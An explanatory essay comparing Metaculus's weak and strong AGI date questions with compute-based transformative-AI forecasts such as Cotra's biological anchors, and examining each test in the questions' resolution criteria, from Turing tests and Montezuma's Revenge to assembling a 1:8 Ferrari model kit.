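# Metaculus AGI Questions and Transformative AI in Compute-Based Forecasts: What Each Predicts and How Much the Definitions Matter

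## What are the two kinds of forecast, and how far apart are their dates?

"AI timelines" usually means forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match people across most kinds of thinking, or change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These are different events, and the best-known forecasts of them use two different methods. One method asks many people for a date and combines their answers. The most quoted example is a pair of questions about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The other method estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, and then when somebody could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced the most influential model of this kind, known as "biological anchors" because it estimates the computation from quantities found in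 biology.

People who want to know when AGI is coming tend to compare the Metaculus and Cotra forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, put both in a single table in its review of timeline forecasts, under the heading "Probability of TAI/AGI by…". TAI stands for transformative AI, which is what Cotra forecasts. It means, roughly, software that would raise world economic growth about tenfold. Epoch AI warned that the forecasts concern "slightly different things", but Metaculus and Cotra differ more than slightly in what they forecast.

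### How a Metaculus date question works

The weak AGI question on Metaculus opened in January 2020. It asks for the date of the first "weakly general" AI system, meaning a single system that can pass a fixed list of tests. The strong AGI question opened in August 2020 and asks for the date of the first "general" system, which must pass harder tests and complete a robotic task.

Anyone can sign up and forecast, and nobody stakes money. As Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, the rewards are leaderboard places, medals, some tournament prizes and the satisfaction of being right. On a date question, users submit a probability distribution over dates. They use sliders to set where the curve peaks and how wide it is, and if they think the answer is either soon or much later, they can add a second curve and weight the two. If the question has an open upper bound, they can also put probability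 on dates beyond the end of the chart.

The site combines these curves into a community prediction and displays its median, the date with half of the probability on either side, and its quartiles, which enclose the middle half. Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight. With the forecasts numbered from oldest to newest, forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√n. If 400 users have active forecasts, the newest has a weight of e²⁰. The fortieth-newest, number 361, has a weight of e¹⁹, or 37% as much, and the oldest have almost no weight. About 1,900 people have forecast on the strong question, but under this formula its median depends mostly on the hundred or so who updated last. By default, the site also withdraws any forecast that its owner has not renewed within a tenth of the question's lifetime.

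Metaculus settles each question by its written resolution criteria, which it compares to a legal contract and which only its administrators can apply. The answer is the date a system met the criteria, even if the administrators decide this later, and whether or not people by then call the system AGI. If events overturn an assumption behind the criteria, the administrators can annul the question, and nobody gets a score.

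Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. It reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the community prediction on those that closed in 2021. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. But neither AGI question has resolved, so this record doesn't directly test the dates forecast for them. Epoch AI made the same reservation in 2022, saying that the crowd had done well historically but nobody knew how well it predicted AI decades ahead.

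### How a compute-based model arrives at a date

Many things might hold up AI progress, but Cotra's model simplifies by treating computation as the main bottleneck, because it is easy to measure and seems to have limited progress in the past. Training compute is the number of FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, used to train an AI model. Cotra's model derives a date in three steps, which Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* explains in detail.

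Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it had taken to "train" the brain. If that means everything one brain computes from birth to age 32, her median is about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 4,000 times what Google used to train its PaLM language model in 2022. If it means all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, the median is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave these two comparisons weights of 5% and 10% in her forecast.

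Cotra gave most of the weight, 65%, to estimates that lie in between. These assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and they vary with how much experience it needs. That depends on how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement, which could be a second or, for some skills, decades. The medians range from 10³² FLOP if that time is short to 10³⁷ if it is long, and Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the report. She gave another 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome and reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

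**Compute available each year.** Three quantities multiply together here:

*E(t) = S(t) × P(t) × A(t)*

*S* is the money a developer will spend on one training run in year *t*, *P* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Their product, *E*, is effective compute. A new method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles effective compute. Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years.

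The forecast, called the crossing date, is the first year in which *E(t)* reaches the requirement. The requirement is a range of possible values, so the forecast is a range of possible years. The probability of crossing by a given year is the share of the requirement estimates that *E(t)* has reached by then.

At Cotra's growth rates, effective compute doubles about 1.3 times a year, which means it grows tenfold every two and a half years. Once spending hits its ceiling, tenfold growth takes about four years. The five factors of ten between the short-feedback and long-feedback estimates therefore correspond to between 13 and 21 years. In the discussion beneath Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader questioned the growth rates, pointing to a study of image classifiers in which algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months, much faster than she assumed. Cotra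 had used that study but deliberately chose a slower rate because, she argued, researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but could not yet aim at a transformative task.

The result was an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median falls in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Strictly, these dates are for when the training run becomes affordable, not for when the AI exists. Cotra thought the model would overstate the chance of TAI in the first few years, when data, testing or regulation could still cause delays, and understate it in the long run, when people may have found another route. She was willing to treat it as a rough forecast of TAI itself for about 10 to 50 years ahead.

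Later models keep the three steps but change their inputs. One model, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its compute requirement on the measured performance of existing systems rather than biology. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate the effective compute needed for fully automated coding. The model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, so growth in effective compute depends partly on how capable the systems already are.

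### The dates in 2022 and in 2026

The methods can be compared at two dates, autumn 2022 and late 2026. The 2022 figures come from Epoch AI's review and from Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which gives the Metaculus medians as of the last day of a forecasting tournament. The 2026 figures are the two Metaculus medians and a forecast from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), published for the AI Futures Project on 10 November. That forecast is for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI.

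| Forecast | Event | Central date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autumn 2022** | | | |
| Weak AGI question | One system passes the shorter list of tests | 2028 | Hadshar |
| Strong AGI question | One system passes the harder list, robotic task included | 2039 (11 October); 2040 (31 October) | Epoch AI; Hadshar |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Training a transformative model becomes affordable | 2052 | Epoch AI |
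| Cotra's personal median, August 2022 | TAI | 2040 | Epoch AI |
| **Late 2026** | | | |
| Weak AGI question | As above | 3 September 2027 (26 October) | Metaculus |
| Strong AGI question | As above | 8 November 2030 (26 October); 15 April 2030 (early December) | Metaculus; Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* |
| AI Futures Project | SAR | "Likely" in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

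In 2022 the compute model's date was 12 or 13 years later than the strong question's median and 24 years later than the weak one's. In 2026 the compute-based forecast for SAR is at least two years earlier than the strong question's median. This reversal is clear only for the strong question, because the weak question's median and the SAR forecast both fall in 2027.

The forecasts overlap more than their medians of 2039 and 2052 suggest. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave the strong question a 63% chance of a date by 2050, and biological anchors gave TAI a 47% chance. In October 2026, the middle half of the strong question's distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month before the reading. Some of that may be due to stale forecasts. Some forecasters may also think that a system already meets the criteria and that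 the administrators will backdate the event once somebody has shown it.

The November forecast is only partly the output of a compute model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had just published new estimates, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, from less than three months before, had given under 4% probability to so large a speed-up by November. So they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. They also considered several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. "Likely in 2027" is their overall judgment from all of these, which makes it more like a Metaculus forecast than Cotra's 2052 was.

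Lifland and colleagues' forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for everything that might happen. The factors that users have attached to Metaculus' strong question include strong regulation, a war over Taiwan and a collapse in funding for AI companies. This difference may explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2030.

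The two forecasts are also not independent. The users' list of factors on the strong question includes the AI Futures Project's November post, and the median moved almost seven months earlier in the six weeks around its publication. Other news arrived in those weeks too, so it is unclear how much of the shift the post caused. Still, a narrowing gap between the two dates is weaker evidence than it would be if neither group read the other's work.

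The closest two medians in the table are Cotra's personal median and the strong question's median in autumn 2022, which were at most a year apart. Cotra's forecast was about an economic upheaval, while the strong question was about a system passing a set of tests, so the similar dates don't show that the forecasts agreed. Someone who expects a system to pass the tests in 2040 and the economy to take another 15 years to respond expects the upheaval much later than Cotra did.

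Forecasters can give different dates and still agree about how fast AI is advancing. Epoch AI suggested two reasons why forecasts from judgment gave earlier dates than forecasts from models in 2022: people might give the models little weight, or they might accept the method but put different numbers into it. The two kinds of forecast may also have been about different events. The definitional gap is the part of a difference in dates that comes only from defining the event differently. In 2022, one person could consistently have believed that a system would pass the strong question's tests in 2040 and that training a transformative one would stay unaffordable until 2052. In 2026, one person can expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and still doubt that any single system will manage the robotic task before 2030. If most forecasters think like that, the dates hardly conflict; otherwise,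 there is a real dispute about how fast AI is advancing.

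## What would settle the weak AGI question?

The weak AGI question resolves when a single AI system can do four things, each of which a typical college-educated person is supposed to find easy:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for chatbots that can pass as human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to;
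- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

In late October 2026, Metaculus was still taking forecasts on the question, although AI had solved math problems that had been open for decades. The pronoun and mathematics tests are no longer hard, but nobody seems to have given a recent system the conversation test or the Atari test under the question's conditions.

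### Pronouns and school mathematics

Winograd questions were meant to test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. By 2019 language models could answer about 90% of the original questions, partly by exploiting words that tend to occur together. This is why the criteria require a "robust" set and give WinoGrande as an example. WinoGrande collected about 44,000 questions and filtered out many that a model could answer from word associations. People scored 94% on it, the best model of the time scored 79%, and guessing would score 50%.

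Models trained specifically on WinoGrande questions had passed 90% by 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI built for general use, scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing five worked examples, just short of 90%. The leading developers then largely moved on to harder benchmarks, so someone would still have to run the test on a newer general-purpose model. The best models of 2026 would very probably pass.

The mathematics test requires a 75th-percentile score on a standard SAT paper from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that was 600 out of 800. This looked hard in 2020, when the best-known language model, GPT-3, accepted only text and often got two-digit multiplication wrong. Three years later GPT-4 scored 700, though not quite under the conditions Metaculus describes, because OpenAI had typed out the questions and supplied images only where needed.

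AI has since gone far beyond school mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced that one of its models had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

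The change in the wording of the SAT test matters more than the pass mark. Early versions allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, but any number of other mathematics problems. A later version drops the limit and requires only that the system work from images. Developers train language models on collections of web pages that probably contain far more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely publish the full contents. Under the early wording, a model could have answered every question correctly and still been disqualified, or the administrators might have been unable to tell whether it qualified.

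### The Loebner test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should try to pass as a person in a written conversation. The Loebner Prize turned his idea into a yearly contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post about the Metaculus question, describes the 2018 finals, which had four judges, four chatbots, four people and four rounds. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes messaging one chatbot and one person, and then had to say which was which. A chatbot that fooled half the judges would win the silver medal, but none ever did. The 2018 winner, Mitsuku, took the bronze. The contest ran once more in 2019, in a format without judges, and then ended.

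The post argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds something the chatbot does badly can spend the rest of the round on it. Metaculus' administrators read the criterion similarly. They noted that Loebner judges had asked chatbots Winograd questions, and said they would expect "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges".

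The best-known recent experiment used a much easier test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, about as often as they picked the people it was up against. They picked GPT-4o, which had no persona, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

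*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a replication with longer, 15-minute games, in which LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-5, both with personas, fooled interrogators 56% and 59% of the time, respectively. The paper notes that this is a narrower margin than in the five-minute version. But LLaMA's result was 56% in both experiments. The drop is between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are different models, so it isn't good evidence that the extra ten minutes helped the interrogators.

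Either rate would usually be enough for a silver medal. A chatbot that fools each judge 59% of the time will fool at least two out of four about 81% of the time, if the judges decide independently. A chatbot that nobody could tell from a person would fool each judge only half the time and win silver 69% of the time. This is a small problem for Metaculus, because the criteria require a system to pass "reliably" and even a perfect imitation would miss the medal in almost a third of contests.

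The larger problem is that these were not Loebner judges. An informed judge knows which questions chatbots tend to get wrong, and the published win rates don't show how a current model would do against one. Opinions already differed in 2023. The post on the Loebner Prize reported that two minutes of questioning by an unpractised judge was usually enough to spot a chatbot, and called a silver medal within about a year hard to imagine. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher writing about GPT-4, was "pretty confident" that a specially fine-tuned version could already pass the conversation, pronoun and mathematics tests. Metaculus forecasters leaned towards the optimists on this test alone, and the site's question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024 with a community prediction of 60%.

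More capable models don't automatically do better on this test. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, gave the example of asking for the population of Norway. An exact answer is useful, but "no idea" sounds more human. A model that can prove theorems has to hide that ability from the judge, along with its typing speed and knowledge of dozens of languages. GPT-4o's 21% shows how badly a capable assistant can do when nobody has told it to play a part. Its developers have little reason to fix this, since they generally want an assistant to admit it is an AI.

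### *Montezuma's Revenge*

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and long falls. The game became notorious among AI researchers because it awards no points until the explorer has climbed down ladders, jumped over a skull and reached the first key. In 2015 DeepMind published a system that learned dozens of Atari games by trial and error, using the score as feedback on its moves. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* because random moves almost never reach the key, which left the system with no points to learn from.

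Researchers had found ways around this by 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. But Agent57 needed billions of frames of play. The Metaculus limit of 100 hours comes to 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, about a ninth of the 200 million that Atari researchers commonly allowed. So in 2020, learning the game quickly was a bigger obstacle than playing it.

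A language model has an advantage over Agent57 because it knows what keys and ladders are for before it starts playing. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested this on the first version of Operator, an OpenAI system that used a web browser by looking at the screen. Its author thought the other three tests had been passed long ago and only the Atari game remained. He built a simplified platform game that Operator could see more easily. Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a badly explained grappling tool, but it couldn't see that it was moving up a ladder and kept stepping off. It finished the game only after he had told it several times what was going wrong. He concluded that Operator could handle the reasoning that *Montezuma's Revenge* requires, but that the visuals and controls were far beyond its abilities.

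Models have improved a great deal since. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the testing software also preserved its earlier reasoning. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. These games test something close to what the Atari test was meant to measure, how quickly a system can work out a new game, but they involve no split-second jumps. *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, is a better comparison for movement. Astra completed it on its own in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

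However, an Epoch AI experiment suggests that 100 hours of practice might not help current models much, because they may not learn from long experience. Epoch had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game, 10 or 30 times in a row. It gave them the rulebook, a list of all the cards and a map, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. But these models are older than Astra, and exploring 24 rooms is much easier than mastering a complicated card game. A model that remembers which rooms it has visited, and what killed it there, may not need much practice.

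Speed could matter more. When GPT-4 was current, Matuschak thought it was too slow to play in real time, and suggested that a dedicated machine and very short commands might solve this. The criteria allow the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that the game could pause while the model thinks. On that reading, a slow model would cost more to test but could still pass. If the administrators insisted on continuous play, a model that takes several seconds to choose a move would not react in time to avoid the first skull.

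Metaculus also asks about a harder version of this test, in which an AI must learn the game in less than 30 minutes. That question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, opened in 2021, and in November 2025 its forecasters expected this to happen in April 2026. If they were roughly right about the pace of progress, 100 hours should be more than enough for an AI to learn the game, though only 62 people had made a forecast.

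### What counts as one system

By 2023, a chatbot, a pronoun solver, an exam solver and an Atari player could together have come close to passing all four tests. But the criteria require a single "unified" system. For example, it must be able to report its progress and identify objects on the screen while playing the game, and to explain its exam answers. This requirement is meant to exclude a product that looks like one system but hands each task to a different specialized model. It also means that results from separate models, such as GPT-4.5's conversations, GPT-4's exam results and Agent57's games, can't be combined into a pass.

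One critic of the question has argued that the clause doesn't achieve its aim. Somebody could fine-tune a single language model on SAT problems, WinoGrande questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would do everything, with no separate Atari module, and it could talk about what it was doing. It would be unified, but it might be no better at anything else and possibly worse. The question doesn't require the explanations to be accurate, either. A defender of the question replied that four such different tasks are hard to combine without producing a system that can do many others, and asked why nobody had tried.

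The critic is right that the clause restricts how the parts of a system fit together but not what its developers may train it on, apart from the early limit on SAT papers. But this loophole matters less than it did in 2020. The models closest to passing in 2026 already write software, do research mathematics and operate computers, so fine-tuning one on an Atari game would add a skill to a system that was already general. In 2020 the worry was that a narrow system might pass, but by 2026 it was at least as likely that a very general system would not have passed simply because nobody had entered it.

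### Why the question is still open

When The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the weak AGI question, the median forecast was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. January 2026 passed with the question's test involving a 1984 video game still outstanding, and by October the median was September 2027. Forecasters had given only even odds of an answer by January 2026, so this wasn't a serious error. It is unusual, though, because most AI forecasts from those years expected progress to come later than it did. Todd cites a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, whose median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 28 years before that date.

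The most likely explanation is that progress on the weak question depends on somebody doing the testing. Its full title asks when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The Loebner Prize no longer takes entries, so a tester would have to recruit informed judges and persuade Metaculus that the format was equivalent. Atari games were a standard way to demonstrate an AI system in the 2010s, but the leading laboratories now compete on other things. In September 2026 AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) listed the main results that OpenAI had published for Astra. They covered mathematics, computer use, programming and professional work, but none of the weak question's four tests. AGI Society's only evidence on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models.

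The list appeared because Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, had said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. Neither defined the term. AGI Society added that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger, internal model, and that the company had used Astra only to formalise and check it. Metaculus' unified-system clause makes the same distinction. The announcement was worth a great deal to OpenAI without an Atari score, and it is hard to see what the company would gain by adding one.

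The weak AGI question still needs someone who cares enough about it to run the Atari and Loebner tests, along with the two easy ones, on the same system. A university group or a determined hobbyist could pay for this. Astra's run through *Portal* cost $571, or about $24 an hour. At that price, 100 hours would cost $2,400. Even if pauses for thought made the Atari test take ten times as long, it would cost about as much as ARC Prize spent on a single evaluation of Astra, which was between $19,000 and $26,000. The Loebner test needs more organisation but less computing.

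The lack of a result is therefore poor evidence of a lack of ability. A failed attempt would be better evidence, but none is on record for current models on any of the four tests. They would almost certainly pass the pronoun and mathematics tests. Evidence from other games suggests that Astra or a successor would probably succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, though the main doubt is whether it could move quickly and precisely enough. The conversation test is harder to predict, because informed judges have had years to learn the habits of chatbots and the published experiments used ordinary participants.

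Forecasters have to give a single date that accounts for all of this. In October 2026 their upper quartile was 1 November 2029, so they gave a one-in-four chance that the question would stay open for at least three more years. Some may think that AI will keep failing one of the tests. Others may expect that nobody will bother to run them, or that the administrators will reject an improvised Loebner contest. The median date of September 2027 doesn't distinguish between these views, so a reader who takes it as a forecast of what AI will be able to do is counting any delay in testing as a delay in the technology.

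The delay can also distort other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in October the median forecast was 28 months. If nobody runs the four tests until 2029, and the system tested is much stronger than they require, that interval will shrink even though AI has not advanced any faster.

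## What does the strong AGI question add, and which test sets its date?

The strong AGI question also asks for one system that passes four tests, but only the Turing test carries over from the weak question, and in a harder form. An exam, a set of programming problems and a robotic task replace the pronouns, the school mathematics and the video game. In the wording that Manifold, a prediction market site, copied for its own version of the question, Metaculus requires a system that can:

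- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

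As of late 2026, the best models would probably pass the programming test and the exam, setting aside a problem with the exam's answer key. Whether they would pass the conversation test is hard to predict, and no robot in published work comes close to building the car.

### The exam and the programming problems

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in 2020. It has about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 44%. The researchers estimated that specialists would average about 90% if each answered only questions from their own field, so one system would have to match a panel of experts to meet the Metaculus threshold. OpenAI's o1 averaged 92% in 2024, and developers have since largely moved on to harder exams.

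The requirement of 75% in every subject is more of a problem, because some of the answer key is wrong. When Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked the exam in 2024, they estimated that 6.5% of all its questions contained errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some of these questions are only badly worded, but where the key itself is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses a mark it could have gained by memorising the key. In 2024, models that averaged in the high 80s on the exam still scored well below 75% on virology. A 2026 model could know far more than the exam requires and still fail because of these errors, unless the administrators accept a corrected version.

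APPS, which Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues published in 2021, collects 10,000 problems from programming websites. The Metaculus test uses the middle of its three difficulty levels, which has problems like those in software job interviews. A program counts only if it gives the right output in every test case, and the model can't generate many programs and submit the best. When APPS came out, the best model solved fewer than 1% of the interview problems under these rules.

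Programming ability has since gone far beyond this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers that had early access to Astra, put it in a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Neither is an APPS score, and the threshold allows only 300 failures among the 3,000 interview problems in the test set, including any caused by faulty test cases. Still, it would be surprising if the best models of 2026 fell short.

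### Two hours with suspicious judges

The conversation test lasts two hours, much longer than the 5- and 15-minute games in which GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fooled most of their interrogators. This gives the judges time to return to an earlier answer and check it. They have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. They can also send or request pictures and recordings. For example, a judge might request a photograph of a participant's kitchen, then another from the opposite corner, and compare the two.

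One critic of the question pointed out that a judge could also identify any mainstream chatbot, however intelligent, simply by asking how to make chemical weapons, because it would respond with a stiff lecture about its principles. To build a version that could pass, a developer would have to remove habits that it deliberately trains into its products. Nobody seems to have published a two-hour test of a current model.

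In other ways the wording is lenient. The system must be able to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough. There is no pass mark, and the judges don't have to know anything about AI, as long as the administrators think the test was well designed.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later worked on a compute-based framework for forecasting AI, wrote a stricter version, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). All judges and human participants must have an expert understanding of AI and the ways it fails, and the participants must do their best to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five participants, the AI would pass if half the judges rated it as more human than one of them.

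This pass mark corrects a fault in the Loebner rules, under which a perfect imitation would have missed the silver medal in almost a third of contests. Suppose four judges each talk to five people and an AI that they can't tell apart from the people. Each judge has a five-in-six chance of mistaking a person for the AI, and at least two of the four will do so 98% of the time. Barnett's choice of judges makes his test harder than the strong question's, but an AI indistinguishable from a person would almost always pass it.

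In October 2025 the median forecast for Barnett's test was 10 May 2029, which implies a little over a 50% chance that an AI will pass it by the end of that year. Forecasters were much more confident about an older test. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) covers a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a computer to pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doesn't. Forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The judges in that bet also get two hours with each participant, but they don't have to be AI experts. Different people forecast on the two questions, 175 on one and 525 on the other, so the choice of judges may not explain the whole gap.

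### Building the car

The Ferrari 312 T4 is a 1979 Formula One car, and the 1:8 model of it is a kit for patient adults. According to Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, the publisher DeAgostini first released the kit in 2014 as a partwork, sold in instalments. Agora Models, a later seller, lists the model in *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* as 55 cm long and 2.65 kg, with a die-cast metal body and plastic details.

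The instructions run to at least 103 stages. In the first, from Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01*, the builder uses two pairs of tweezers, a small pair of scissors and cotton buds, and decorates the front spoiler with sponsors' logos. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02*, the builder installs six trumpet-shaped engine parts in order, without pressing on a mesh that could deform. The fit is so exact that some of the holes may need adjusting. In stage 28, from Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 04*, the builder fits a dial into the pressure gauge of a one-eighth-scale fire extinguisher. Stage 103, in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, is part of an optional section that replaces the rear wing, so the standard car takes about a hundred stages. Even in this section, a careless reader could glue a part that must stay unglued for now because the assembly is temporary.

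Metaculus allows the robot whatever arms and tools suit the job, sets no time limit, and requires only one success. But the robot has to work autonomously, and the instructions are written for a builder who can feel when a hole is slightly too tight.

GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate because it does so well on other kinds of test. In *RoboBuilder*, Bhat, Uy and colleagues (2026) gave it control of a simulated robot arm, four camera views and dimensioned drawings of 15 objects, most of them IKEA furniture. Each object took between two and nine steps. Astra finished all the steps for seven objects, but only one, a table, had every part within 10 mm of its proper place. *RoboBuilder* also included 280 single-step tasks. Across the conditions tested, Astra placed the part within 10 mm at most 69% of the time and within 1 mm at most 6% of the time.

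An error of 10 mm makes a table crooked, and on the Ferrari it is probably wider than the pressure gauge. The simulator also made assembly easier, because it joined two parts once they were properly in contact, with no screws or glue. When Bhat and colleagues 3D-printed two of the objects for a real robot, Astra couldn't assemble one and set the pegs of the other unevenly. *Fabrica* (2025), an earlier project in which two robot arms assembled objects from computer-aided design files, also found a noticeable drop in performance from simulation to reality.

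Following a picture manual is difficult. *JARVIS* (2026) tested nine models on simulated LEGO building, and the best scored 17 out of 100. When three of the stronger models started from a small structure, their average score fell from 40 with one or two bricks to add to 18 with three to five. Before any robot moved, the model that understood the manuals best correctly identified only a quarter of the required steps. The tested models, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are well behind Astra, so the scores are probably out of date. For a kit with a hundred stages, the drop over just a few bricks is more worrying than the low scores.

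Robots do better when their developers train them on the object they have to build. The closest published match to the Ferrari is a toy car that takes about two minutes to build. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot on eight hours of data from this task, and the robot fully succeeded in 9 of 20 trials. After training on a ten-stage toy that takes five minutes to build, it finished in 2 of 10 trials, while three other methods never did. The robot could detect that it had missed a screw, raise its arm and try again, which any builder of the Ferrari would have to do often. But it had learned from recordings of the task, whereas Metaculus requires a system that can work from instructions.

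Long jobs are hard even for a robot that is good at each part of them. The two-armed robot in *FurnitureVLA* (2026) attached each part of a real IKEA side table at least 93% of the time when it attempted that part alone, but completed the whole table only 73% of the time. The table has four legs, and 0.93⁴ is 0.75, so the small chance of failure on each leg accounts for nearly all of the difference. The developers had replaced the screws with magnets, which pulled parts together from a centimetre away.

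If each stage succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the model, the chance of completing *n* stages is *pⁿ*. For a kit with 100 stages:

| Success rate per stage | Chance of completing the car |
|---|---|
| 93% | 0.07% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An even chance of finishing the car from one kit requires a 99.3% success rate at each stage. One success is enough, so a laboratory could keep trying, but at 95% per stage it would need about 117 kits for an even chance of finishing one car.

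These figures are too pessimistic for a robot that can undo its mistakes. General-purpose models have so far shown little of this ability. When the *JARVIS* researchers disturbed 25 partly finished tasks, attempts at recovery raised the average score by less than half a point. Targeted practice works better. The robot in *BrickCraft-Duo* (2026) completed three long brick models in only 1 of 15 attempts at first, and in 11 of 15 after its developers refined its skills. A well-funded group could practise the Ferrari's weak stages one at a time in the same way, and might succeed years before robots could assemble an unfamiliar kit. Academic projects are much smaller. The 21 objects in *Manual2Skill++* (2025), another system that works from manuals, have 85 assembly steps in total, fewer than the Ferrari has stages.

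### Why the slowest test sets the date

The strong question can't resolve until one system meets every criterion, so its date is that of the last test passed. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates of the four tests, then

*P*(question resolved by year *t*) = *P*(max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄) ≤ *t*).

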